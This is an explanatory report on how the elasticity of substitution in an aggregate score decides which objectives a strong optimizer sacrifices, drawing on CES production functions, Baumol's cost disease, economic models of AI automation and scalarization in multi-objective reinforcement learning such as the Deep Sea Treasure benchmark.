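# How substitutability between objectives decides what a strong optimizer sacrifices

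## Combining several objectives into one score

Multi-objective optimization deals with choices that must serve several goals at once. For example, a city splits its budget between roads and clinics, and a company training a language model wants it to give helpful answers but refuse dangerous requests. Usually no option is best on every goal, so the person or algorithm choosing needs a way to compare an option that is strong on one goal with an option that is strong on another. The common solution is to combine the goals into a single score and search for the option with the highest score.

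The ways of combining objectives into one score differ mainly in how far a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. If a city's score is the sum of its results for roads and clinics, enough new road can make up for closing every clinic. If the score is the product, no amount of road can, because a zero for clinics makes the whole score zero. If the score is the level of whichever goal is doing worst, and that is clinics, new road adds nothing until the clinics catch up. The sum and the product hardly differ while the optimizer (the person or program that does the search) makes small adjustments around a balanced starting point. They diverge when it searches hard, because a hard search ends wherever the score is highest, and under a sum that may be a city with no clinics.

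Economists worked out most of the relevant theory to describe how firms combine labour with machines and how consumers combine goods. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, use the same functions under different names.

### A budget of 100

A *component* is one of the quantities that go into the score: an objective, a reward, an attribute of the world, or one person's welfare. Its lowest possible level is zero. An *aggregator* is the function that turns the levels of all components into one score. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it a scalarization. Economists call it a production function when the components are a firm's inputs and a utility function when they are a consumer's goods.

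Suppose an optimizer has a budget of 100 to divide between two components, at levels x1 and x2. Each unit of component 1 uses 1 of the budget, and each unit of component 2 uses 2. The *feasible set*, everything the optimizer could bring about, consists of all pairs with x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 100. It is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 50). The pair (40, 20) lies inside the triangle and uses only 80, so the optimizer could raise either component without lowering the other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible outcomes in which no component can rise without another falling. Here it is the line from (100, 0) to (0, 50), where the optimizer has used the whole budget.

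Along the frontier, the optimizer can get two more units of component 1 for each unit of component 2 it gives up, but this exchange rate alone doesn't determine which point is best. Whether the trade raises the score depends on the aggregator, specifically on its *marginal rate of substitution*, the amount of component 1 that exactly makes up, in score, for the loss of one (small) unit of component 2. The optimizer gains by giving up component 2 while this rate is below 2, and by giving up component 1 while it is above 2. It stops where the rate equals 2, or where it has none left of the component it is giving up. An optimum at which at least one component is at its lowest possible level is a *corner solution*.

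With the plain sum x1 + x2, the rate is 1 everywhere, meaning one unit of component 1 always makes up for losing one unit of component 2. The optimizer gets two units of component 1 for each unit of component 2 it gives up, so every trade raises the score by one point, and it keeps trading until it reaches (100, 0). With the product x1·x2, the rate is x1/x2, which rises as component 2 becomes scarce. It is 1 where the levels are equal, 2 at (50, 25) and 8 at (80, 10). The optimizer stops at (50, 25), where the rate equals the two units it gets per trade. Both functions treat the two components alike, and the available trade is the same in both cases. The sum leads to a corner because a unit of component 2 adds the same amount to the score however little of it is left.

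### The elasticity of substitution

How fast the marginal rate of substitution climbs as the mix grows lopsided is thus the property that matters, and economists measure it with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two components chosen when their relative cost changes by one percent. If component 2 becomes 1% dearer relative to component 1, an optimizer whose score has σ = 4 raises x1/x2 by about 4%, and one whose score has σ = 0.5 raises it by about half a percent. In symbols, Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, writes it for a firm that buys its inputs as cheaply as it can:

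σ = − d ln(x1/x2) / d ln(c1/c2)

where c1 and c2 are the unit costs. Because the definition compares percentages, it does not depend on units, which is convenient when one component comes in dollars and the other in, say, lives or test scores.

John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, σ, in 1932, and Joan Robinson did so independently in 1933. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* quotes Hicks's aim of measuring "the ease with which the varying factor can be substituted for others" and reports Abba Lerner's 1933 observation that σ describes the curvature of the lines joining equally good combinations. σ is infinite when the lines are straight and zero when they bend at a right angle. It can vary from one combination to the next, but a convenient family of functions keeps it constant. That family became standard after a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha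 Minhas and Robert Solow. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits them with making it popular and lists earlier appearances in papers by Solow and by Trevor Swan in 1956, and possibly by Dickinson in 1954. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) discusses this as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery. The mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had already treated the same functions as generalized means in their 1934 book *Inequalities*.

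### One formula for the sum, the product and the minimum

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution family, CES for short, has the form

score = (w1·x1^ρ + w2·x2^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weights w1 and w2 are positive and add up to 1. Each additional component adds a term to the bracket. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity. Reinforcement-learning papers write it as p and call the functions p-means. Some economists write the exponent with the opposite sign, as HET Website does, which gives σ = 1/(1 + ρ), so the same value of ρ can mean different elasticities in different texts.

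At ρ = 1, the exponents disappear and the score is the *weighted sum* w1·x1 + w2·x2. Here σ is infinite, and economists call the components perfect substitutes.

At ρ = 0 the formula is undefined, because it contains 1/ρ, but it has a limit as ρ approaches 0. Bergstrom finds the limit by taking the logarithm of the score, which is ln(w1·x1^ρ + w2·x2^ρ) / ρ. As ρ approaches 0, the weighted sum approaches 1, so the numerator and denominator both approach 0. L'Hôpital's rule then gives the limit w1·ln x1 + w2·ln x2. Exponentiating gives x1^w1 · x2^w2, the weighted geometric mean. This is the *product rule*, with σ = 1. Economists call it the Cobb-Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who used it for production in 1928. In social choice theory, where the components are people's welfare levels, it is called Nash welfare.

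As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the score approaches the smaller of x1 and x2. Dividing both levels by the smaller one and pulling that factor out of the formula shows why. Inside the bracket, the smaller component contributes only its weight, and the larger one contributes practically nothing because its ratio to the smaller one is above 1 and is raised to a huge negative power. The whole bracket is raised to a power close to zero, so it tends to 1, leaving only the level of the worst component. This limit, where σ = 0, is the *minimum rule*, also called Leontief, maximin or egalitarian welfare. The weights no longer affect the score, so a designer who wants the rule to treat components unequally has to rescale the levels themselves. A teaching text from the Minneapolis Fed does this by putting a coefficient on each input inside the minimum.

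When ρ is greater than 1, the score rewards imbalance, so an optimizer facing fixed unit costs puts all its resources into one objective. In the limit of large ρ, only the highest component counts. From here on, this report considers only ρ ≤ 1.

The optimizer's choice follows in two steps. For a CES score the marginal rate of substitution, in units of component 1 per unit of component 2, is (w2/w1)·(x1/x2)^(1/σ). At an optimum inside the frontier it must equal the cost ratio c2/c1. Solving for the mix gives

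x1/x2 = (w1·c2 / w2·c1)^σ

With equal weights and costs of 1 and 2, this is just 2^σ. The budget then fixes the amounts.

| Score | σ | Component 1 | Component 2 | Share of budget spent on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | infinite | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| CES, ρ = 0.75 | 4 | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11% |
| CES, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33% |
| Product rule, ρ = 0 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Harmonic mean, ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 41.4 | 29.3 | 59% |
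| Minimum rule | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 67% |

Component 2 costs more, so the optimizer buys very little of it at high elasticities. Under the product rule, it splits the budget evenly. Below σ = 1, it spends more than half the budget on component 2 to keep it from falling behind.

Only the weighted sum produces an exact zero. At any finite σ (with ρ still below 1), the first small amount of a missing component raises the score so steeply that the optimizer always keeps some. But that amount may be too small to be useful. At σ = 10, the optimizer keeps about a tenth of a unit of component 2 out of a possible 50, and many real things stop working long before they run out. Groth (2015) makes this point about raw materials in *Natural resources and economic growth*, a chapter of lecture notes, arguing that there must physically be some minimum amount below which a resource can no longer do its job,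 whatever a smooth function implies.

The weights are raised to the same exponent as the costs, so σ also determines how much they matter. If component 2 has twice the weight of component 1, this offsets its higher cost, and the formula gives a ratio of 1 for every finite σ. At σ = 4, this change in weights moves the optimizer's allocation from (88.9, 5.6) to (33.3, 33.3). At σ = 0.5, the allocation moves to the same point from (41.4, 29.3), a much smaller change. Guessing the weights is therefore much riskier with a high-elasticity score.

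### Essential components

σ also describes how a score changes when a component disappears, whether or not an optimizer caused it. A component is *essential* if the whole score goes to zero when that component does, however large the others are. The term comes from production theory. In *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output*, Irmen and Maußner (2014) call labour essential if output goes to zero as labour does, with capital held fixed.

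In the CES family, every component is essential when σ is 1 or less, and none is when σ is above 1. When σ is 1, the score is a product, so one factor of zero makes it zero. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x2^ρ grows without limit as x2 approaches zero. The bracket grows with it, and raising the bracket to the negative power 1/ρ sends the score to zero. When σ is above 1, ρ is between 0 and 1, so the term for component 2 vanishes and leaves a positive score of w1^(1/ρ)·x1.

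How much survives depends on σ. Take two equally weighted components at the same level and remove one. The fraction of the score that remains is (1/2)^(1/ρ):

| σ | Loss of score when one of two equal components goes to zero |
|---|---|
| infinite (sum) | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 87.5% |
| 1.25 | 97% |
| 1 or less | 100% |

At σ = 1, losing any component reduces the score to zero, however many components there are. Above σ = 1, some of the score remains, but the change is gradual. At σ = 1.25, losing a component still removes nearly all of the score, though the loss shrinks as the number of components grows. At σ = 2, losing one of ten equal components lowers the score by 19%.

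Being essential also protects a component only weakly, because it means only that the score is zero when the component is zero. Most of the drop in the score can come when the component is already very close to zero. A component with a weight of 0.01 in a product is as essential as any other, yet the score drops by less than 5% if that component falls from 100 to 1.

Holding one component fixed also caps the score when σ is below 1, but not when σ = 1. If component 2 stays at 25, the harmonic mean (σ = 0.5) is 40 when component 1 is 100 and 49.9 when it is 10,000, and it never reaches 50. The product rule (σ = 1) gives 50 and 500 for the same values, and its score can rise without limit. Groth makes the same distinction for an economy that runs on an exhaustible resource such as oil. If σ between the resource and other inputs is above 1, the economy can do without the resource. If σ is below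 1, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit, so output must fall toward zero as the resource runs out, unless technology improves. The product rule is the only case in which the resource is essential but enough capital can produce any amount of output from each remaining unit.

Irmen and Maußner prove that if one of a score's two components is essential, meaning the score is zero without it, the gain from one more unit of the other component goes to zero as that other component grows without limit. They assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both components doubles the score, and positive but diminishing gains from each. With constant returns, the score per unit of component 1 depends only on the ratio of the two components, so letting component 1 grow forever has the same effect on it as letting component 2 shrink to nothing. Because component 2 is essential,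 the score per unit of component 1 goes to zero. The gain from one more unit of component 1 is always smaller than this average, so it goes to zero too.

Their paper also contains an example that no CES function can reproduce. In the present notation, the score has the form x2 + x1·x2/(x1 + x2), which is zero without component 2 but still equals x2 without component 1. In the CES family, the components are either all essential or all dispensable, so a designer who regards one objective as indispensable and another as a bonus needs a different function.

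### Additive scores that are not sums of substitutes

An additive score does not necessarily let any component make up for any other, although people often assume it does. Consider the score ln x1 + ln x2 and two ways to spend the budget of 100, (90, 5) and (50, 25). The plain sum of levels favors the lopsided pair, 95 to 75, but the sum of logarithms favors the balanced pair, 7.13 to 6.11. The sum of logarithms also falls toward minus infinity as x2 approaches zero. It ranks all outcomes exactly as the product of x1 and x2 does, because it is the logarithm of that product, and taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger.

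"Additive" usually means *additively separable*, which requires that the score, or some increasing function of it, be a sum of terms that each depend on a single component. Every member of the CES family with a finite ρ has this property. When ρ is not zero, summing w·x^ρ/ρ over the components gives the same ranking as the CES score. At ρ = −1, this means summing −w/x, and every component is essential. Only the minimum rule is not additively separable, so an additively separable score can have any σ above zero. Perfect substitutability is the special case in which each term is linear.

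Two scores that rank all certain outcomes alike can rank gambles differently. Suppose one option gives a geometric mean of 10 for sure, and another gives 1 or 30 with equal chances. An optimizer that maximizes the expected geometric mean takes the gamble, since its average is 15.5. An optimizer that maximizes the expected sum of logarithms takes the safe 10. The choice between the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms therefore matters for a program trained on average reward.

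### Whose elasticity

The *proxy* is the score the optimizer is given, and the *true value* is what its designer cares about. Each has its own elasticity, and the two may well differ. In the running example, if the proxy is the sum and the true value is the product, the optimizer chooses (100, 0), where the true value is zero. If the proxy is the product and the true value is the sum, it chooses (50, 25), where the true value is 75 out of a possible 100. The size of the loss depends on the components' costs, so a proxy with too low an elasticity is not always the safer mistake. If component 1 cost 0.01 instead of 1, the sum could reach 10,000, but an optimizer following the minimum rule would stop at about 50 of each component.

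The designer knows σ for the proxy because they wrote the proxy down, but someone has to estimate σ for the true value. Economists have struggled to estimate σ even between capital and labour, two inputs with prices and decades of statistics. Nerlove surveyed their attempts and found that slight changes in the period or definitions tended to produce drastically different estimates.

### What makes an optimizer strong

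Claims about strong optimization are easy to misread because an optimizer can be strong in at least three ways, which affect the mix of objectives differently.

A stronger optimizer may have *a larger budget*. With a CES score and fixed unit costs, this scales up the amounts it chooses but leaves their ratio unchanged, because the marginal rate of substitution depends only on x1/x2. Raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 moves the choice from (50, 25) to (500, 250) under the product rule, and from (100, 0) to (1,000, 0) under the sum. A larger budget therefore doesn't change which components the optimizer drops.

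The optimizer may find a better technique, a shortcut or a loophole that makes some components easier to raise and leaves the others as hard to raise as before. Because their relative difficulty has changed, the optimizer chooses a different mix, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether the other components rise or fall.

The optimizer may instead use *sharper selection*, picking the top-scoring option more reliably from the same feasible set at the same costs. Suppose it draws random splits of the 100, all equally likely, and keeps the one with the highest score. With a single draw, component 2 averages 25 whatever the score is. If the score is the plain sum, component 2 averages 5 in the best of nine draws and 0.5 in the best of 99. Under the product rule, it averages 25 however many draws the optimizer makes, and the winning splits get closer to (50, 25) as the number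 of draws grows. Weak selection can therefore hide a score's tendency to favor extreme splits. A designer who tests the sum with nine draws and deploys it with a million will see component 2's average fall from 5 to nearly zero.

A component is *sacrificed* when the optimizer drives it toward its lowest possible level, as happens to component 2 when selection sharpens under the sum. A component is *frozen* when the optimizer stops improving it because further improvement would not raise the score. Suppose component 2 cannot rise above 20. Under the minimum rule, the optimizer spends 40 to bring component 2 to 20 and another 20 to bring component 1 to the same level. Spending the remaining 40 would not raise the score, so component 1 is frozen at 20. Under the product rule, the optimizer would spend that money too, and component 1 would reach 60.

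## When a component is abandoned as the optimizer grows stronger

A technique that makes only one component cheaper changes the mix of components, whereas a larger budget doesn't. Suppose the city from the earlier example buys a machine that lays road at a hundredth of the old cost, while each clinic needs as many nurses as before. The city could keep every clinic open and still build far more road. Whether it does depends on whether the elasticity of its score is above or below 1.

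### How the budget splits when one cost falls

With a CES score, the optimizer buys each component in proportion to (w/c)^σ, where w is the component's weight and c its unit cost. Spending is the amount times the cost, so spending on a component is proportional to w^σ·c^(1−σ). Component 2's share of the budget is therefore

share2 = w2^σ·c2^(1−σ) / (w1^σ·c1^(1−σ) + w2^σ·c2^(1−σ))

When each unit of component 1 takes fewer resources, c1 falls, and only the term with c1^(1−σ) changes. If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the term grows without limit as c1 approaches zero, and component 2's share of the budget goes to zero. If σ is below 1, the term goes to zero and component 2 receives nearly the whole budget. At σ = 1, c1 drops out of the formula, and component 2 keeps a share equal to its weight.

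The table shows this for a budget of 100, equal weights and a cost of 1 for component 2, as component 1's cost falls from 1 to 0.01.

| σ | Component 2 when c1 = 1 | when c1 = 0.1 | when c1 = 0.01 | Component 1 when c1 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (sum) | any split | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 9,901 |
| 1.25 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 7,597 |
| 1 (product) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
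| 0.5 | 50 | 76 | 91 | 909 |
| 0 (minimum) | 50 | 91 | 99 | 99 |

The threshold follows from the definition of σ. When each unit of component 1 takes 1% fewer resources, the optimizer raises the ratio x1/x2 by about σ percent, so the resources used for component 1 relative to component 2 change by about σ − 1 percent. This is a 1% rise at σ = 2, which moves resources from component 2 to component 1, and a 0.5% fall at σ = 0.5, which moves them the other way. Economists call components *gross substitutes* when σ is above 1 and *gross complements* when it is below.

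An elasticity just above 1 delays the loss of component 2 but doesn't prevent it. At σ = 1.25, a tenfold fall in cost lowers component 2 from 50 to 36, a hundredfold fall lowers it to 24, and a millionfold fall lowers it to 3. Someone who saw only the tenfold fall might reasonably take the change for a modest adjustment.

Real optimizers tend to gain budget and technique together. Above σ = 1, a larger budget raises component 2's level, while technique that makes only component 1 cheaper lowers it. Once component 1 takes most of the budget, component 2's level is roughly proportional to the budget times c1^(σ−1). Each tenfold fall in component 1's cost then requires a tenfold larger budget to hold component 2 steady at σ = 2, and a hundredfold larger one at σ = 3. If both costs fall by the same factor, the effect is the same as a larger budget and the mix doesn't change, so a strengthening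 optimizer abandons a component only when relative costs change.

At a finite σ, component 2 still never reaches exactly zero, however little budget a unit of component 1 takes. Spending one more unit of budget on a component raises the score in proportion to w·x^(ρ−1)/c, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. In the σ = 2 row, component 2 stops falling at 0.99, where the gain per unit of budget is 0.50 for both components. The gains are equal because a unit of component 1 takes a hundredth as much budget as a unit of component 2 and adds a hundredth as much to the score.

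The guarantee applies only to components included in the score, since a component with zero weight gets a zero share at every σ. It also assumes that the optimizer can buy arbitrarily small amounts. If clinics come only in whole units, the optimizer closes all of them when σ = 4.

### The shape of the frontier

In these examples, each unit of a component takes as much of the budget as the last. Often, though, later improvements are harder than the first ones, which also protects components from being abandoned. Suppose raising a component to level x takes a budget of c·x^k. With k = 1, the frontier is straight. With k = 2, doubling the level takes four times the budget, and the frontier bulges outward.

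At an optimum inside the frontier, the last bit of budget must add equally to the score through either component. A little more of a component adds to the score in proportion to w·x^(ρ−1) and costs an amount proportional to c·x^(k−1). Setting the ratio of gain to cost equal for the two components gives

x1/x2 = (w1·c2 / w2·c1)^(1/(k−ρ))

For k = 1 the exponent is σ, as before. Raising k by one has the same effect on the exponent as lowering ρ by one, so curving the frontier can change the ratio in the same way as curving the aggregator. For example, a weighted sum with k = 2 gives the same ratio as the product rule with k = 1.

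Suppose an optimizer maximizes a weighted sum of two components, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. On the straight frontier x1 + x2 = 100, it goes to the corner at (100, 0), because every unit shifted from component 2 to component 1 slightly raises the sum. On the circular frontier x1² + x2² = 100², it chooses about (72, 69). Near the corner of the circle, giving up the last unit of component 1 adds about 14 units of component 2, which raises the sum unless component 1 has more than about 14 times the weight of component 2.

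Diminishing returns in each component can therefore keep the optimizer of a sum from abandoning either one for a long time, but they leave the threshold at σ = 1. If each component is measured by x^k instead of x, the budget constraint is straight again and the score is a CES function with exponent ρ/k. Dividing ρ by k > 1 brings it closer to zero but doesn't change its sign, and the sign determines whether spending on component 2 rises or falls when component 1's cost coefficient falls. With k = 2, a plain sum divides the budget as a score with σ = 2 would on a straight frontier. If the budget is 100 and component 1's cost coefficient falls from 1 to 0.01, spending on component 2 falls from 50 to about 1, and its level falls from 7.1 to about 1.

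The frontier can also bend inward. If progress on a component makes further progress on it easier, k is below 1, and the exponent ρ/k reaches 1 before ρ does. An optimizer then goes to a corner even for some scores with finite σ. For k = 0.5, this happens when σ is 2 or more. Reinforcement-learning problems can have such frontiers, which are a particular problem for weighted sums.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economic version, in which machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate. When σ between tasks is at most 1, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with little data. When σ is above 1, it flows to the tasks at which machines are already productive. Those tasks generate more data and attract more capital, which could confine automation to a small set of tasks. The paper finds that automation still spreads when tasks are weak substitutes, with σ between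 1 and a higher threshold set by the diminishing returns to data.

### Baumol's cost disease

Something like the falling-cost experiment has happened in economies for centuries. Machines made food and manufactured goods much cheaper, but a string quartet still needs four players. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors rises. This pattern is called *Baumol's cost disease* because it shifts production toward the activities that improve least, which slows average productivity growth.

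In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones build this into a CES model of the whole economy with σ below 1. As automated goods become plentiful, their price drops, and because demand for them responds weakly, total spending on them drops too. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until almost nothing is left for people to do. Labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks that need people have become expensive. Growth in this economy depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

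The evidence for Baumol's claim about prices is strong. Pete Klenow, one of the economists polled in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease*, said the inverse relation between productivity and price trends across industries is obvious in the data. According to a review by ESRI, the Irish research institute, William Nordhaus tested Baumol's claims on American industries from 1948 to 2001 and also found that prices rose faster where productivity grew slowly. The evidence on spending is weaker. Nordhaus found that real output grew faster in the high-productivity industries, and that the slow industries' share of spending had only a weak tendency to rise.

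Those results fit a σ somewhat below 1 better than one near zero. At any σ above zero, buyers shift toward whatever has become cheaper, so the real quantities should diverge, as Nordhaus found. They would stay in fixed proportion only under the minimum rule. How far the share of spending moves depends on the difference between σ and 1, so it moves only slightly if σ is not far below 1.

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, measured how much the shift has slowed growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), using data on 63 American industries from 1949 to 2019. Growth averaged 0.57% a year. Had each industry kept its initial share of the economy, it would have averaged 0.81%, and productivity would have been 18% higher by 2019.

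Their model of household demand also includes both sides of the threshold. Goods and services as a whole are complements, so services took a larger share of spending as goods became cheap. Within services, however, the fast-improving and slow-improving kinds are substitutes. If productivity in the slow kind grows too slowly, households replace it with the fast kind until the slow kind's share of spending goes to zero. The model combines both cases by nesting one aggregator inside another, with a different σ at each level, and the designer of a score can do the same.

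Spending shares are imperfect evidence about σ because they also change as people get richer. Duernecker and his co-authors find that goods are necessities and slow-improving services are luxuries, so rising incomes would shift spending toward those services even if relative prices didn't change. Under a CES score, a larger budget alone doesn't change the shares. Some of the apparent complementarity in the history of services may therefore be an effect of rising incomes.

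### Weak links in automation

The table of levels above doesn't show how much the optimizer gains from the hundredfold fall in component 1's cost. The fall raises the CES score from 50 to about 2,500 at σ = 2, to 500 at σ = 1, and to only 165 at σ = 0.5, where the score could not pass 200 even if component 1 were free. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and several co-authors have used this ceiling to estimate what artificial intelligence might do for economic growth. They call the tasks that hold output back *weak links*.

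In the main model of *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a CES combination of tasks, each done by people or machines, and set σ between tasks at 0.3. They cannot observe this number directly, so they start from estimates of σ between capital and labour, which they cite as 0.3 in one literature survey and between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent studies. These estimates include the possibility of moving a task from people to machines. The σ between tasks excludes that possibility, so it should be lower. The argument is reasonable, but the figure of 0.3 looks more precise than it is, because economists have struggled to estimate σ between capital and labour since Nerlove's survey in the 1960s.

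Computers provide a more direct check. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and the price of computing has fallen sharply. If σ between computing and everything else were above 1, the share of income going to computers should have risen sharply. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of American business income during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1. The rise in the 1990s doesn't fit as easily, since prices were already falling then. Their model can explain it, because giving machines more tasks raises the share, while better machines lower it. But if both effects are present, σ cannot be inferred from the share alone.

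They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and the output of all other tasks stayed as it was. If those tasks account for a share s of total cost, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Infinite software would raise output by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely at a computer might account for a third of the economy, and infinite productivity there would add about 18% at σ = 0.3. The answer depends heavily on σ:

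| σ | Output after infinite productivity in one third of the economy |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | infinite |

The 18% also depends on the rest of the economy staying unchanged. An optimizer with a budget would move its savings on component 1 to component 2. If displaced workers could do the remaining tasks at the going cost, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 78%. That assumption about retraining is optimistic, but the larger gain shows that most of the benefit of a cheap component can come from the resources it frees for the scarce one.

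Jones and Tonetti attribute historical growth more to moving tasks to machines than to improving machines at the tasks they already had. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stopped expanding in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would have kept improving at the old tasks, and their share of income would have fallen to practically nothing, compared with 42% in the actual data. The result depends on an unusual measurement, since they asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks had been automated in each decade. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

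In simulations of the future, automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

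Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the forecast but not the algebra. He expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. In the budget example, this would mean that the cost of nearly every component falls together, which has the same effect as a larger budget and leaves the proportions unchanged. He expects some other weak links to remain, including energy, so σ would matter again for whichever inputs stay scarce. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a related conclusion, that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. These disagreements are mostly about how evenly costs will fall, which evidence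 on σ can't settle.

### Where an economy differs from an optimizer

Economic evidence shows that spending responds to relative costs roughly as the formula describes, which supports the mechanism. But it doesn't supply a value of σ for anyone's objectives. An elasticity of 0.3 between tasks describes how factories and offices turn work into output. It doesn't determine how much honesty should count against helpfulness in a language model's score, or clinics against roads in a city's, since the designer chooses σ for those scores.

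The assumption of constant elasticity also becomes more doubtful as the changes get larger. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, relates human and AI labour with a single fixed parameter, although according to its documentation the real pattern is probably richer and will change over time. A score written as a CES function has the same σ at every scale because σ is part of the formula, but the true value behind the score may not have a constant σ. A designer who judged the trade-offs correctly near (50, 50) has little basis for judging them at (9,901, 1).

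When computing gets cheaper, statisticians can see the price fall and track how spending changes. Designers usually have no comparable signal when a learning algorithm finds an easy way to raise one component of the reward. They may learn that this component has become relatively easier to raise only after the others have fallen, and by then the optimizer may be far along the σ = 2 row of the table.

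A budget model also assumes that component 2 loses only the resources that go elsewhere. An optimizer may find ways of raising component 1 that damage component 2 directly, as when a city demolishes clinics to make room for road. Such a discovery changes the frontier, and spending half the budget on clinics no longer guarantees that there will be 50 of them. A score with a low σ that counts the clinics still penalizes the demolition heavily. But the formula for spending shares can't predict how many clinics survive, because it assumes that the cost of a clinic doesn't depend on how much road the city builds.

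## Weighted sums and the objectives they drop

With fixed unit costs, the weighted sum is the only score in the CES family that lets an optimizer reduce a component to zero. It is also the usual choice in reinforcement learning, mostly because it is convenient. A reinforcement-learning program collects a reward at each step and tries to maximize its expected *return*, the total of those rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the main reinforcement-learning methods for language models from the same objective, the expected value of a single number attached to each sequence of outputs. A designer with several rewards therefore has to combine them into one number. A weighted sum gives the same total whether the designer weights the rewards at every step or first adds up each reward over all the steps and then weights the totals.

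Under the product rule, it matters whether the objectives are multiplied at each step or after the steps are added up. If one step yields (4, 0) and the next yields (0, 4), the product is 0 at each step, but the product of the totals is 16. Many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a non-linear score breaks the additivity this equation requires. In its example, a program has to save time while keeping its first objective above a threshold. The program ends up with a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that another policy does at least as well on both objectives and better on one.

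A weighted sum also gives the same answer whether we average the scores of many attempts or score their average outcome. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) distinguish these two methods in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*. With a geometric mean, the two can give different answers. Suppose a program ends at (100, 0) half the time and at (0, 100) the other half. The geometric mean of each attempt is 0, but the geometric mean of the average outcome, (50, 50), is 50. The average score matters to an engineer who needs one good neural-network design from a single search, while the score of the average outcome matters to the operator of a traffic light that runs all day.

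### Outcomes that no weights select

Some good outcomes never have the highest weighted sum. Suppose an optimizer can choose among (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45). All three are on the Pareto frontier, and the product rule picks (45, 45), but no positive weights give that option the highest weighted sum. With weights a and b, the two extremes score 100a and 100b, which average 50(a + b). At least one of them therefore scores 50(a + b) or more, while (45, 45) scores 45(a + b).

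The same argument rules out every outcome that lies inside a line joining two others. On a frontier that curves inward all the way, only the two ends are left. On a straight frontier, the outcomes in the middle tie with the ends at one ratio of weights, and any other ratio makes the optimizer choose one of the ends. Changing the weights moves the optimizer's choice smoothly only where the frontier bulges outward, as on the circular frontier from earlier.

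### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that scalarization has fundamental limitations as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. In 2011, Vamplew and several co-authors published Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that has since become a standard test. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. Each move subtracts one point from its time score, and the game ends when it reaches one of ten treasures. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, so there are ten Pareto-optimal outcomes.

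| Steps to the treasure | Value in the original game | Value in the convex version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 23.7 |

Linear weights can reach only two of the ten treasures in the original game, the nearest and the deepest. Going from the nearest to the deepest takes 18 more steps and gains 123 points of treasure. If a point is worth more than 18/123 of a step, or about 0.146, the optimizer takes the deepest treasure. If it is worth less, the optimizer takes the nearest. At exactly 18/123, both score −0.85, and the other eight score between −2.7 and −9.5. Trying more weights doesn't help, because every other ratio selects the nearest treasure or the deepest.

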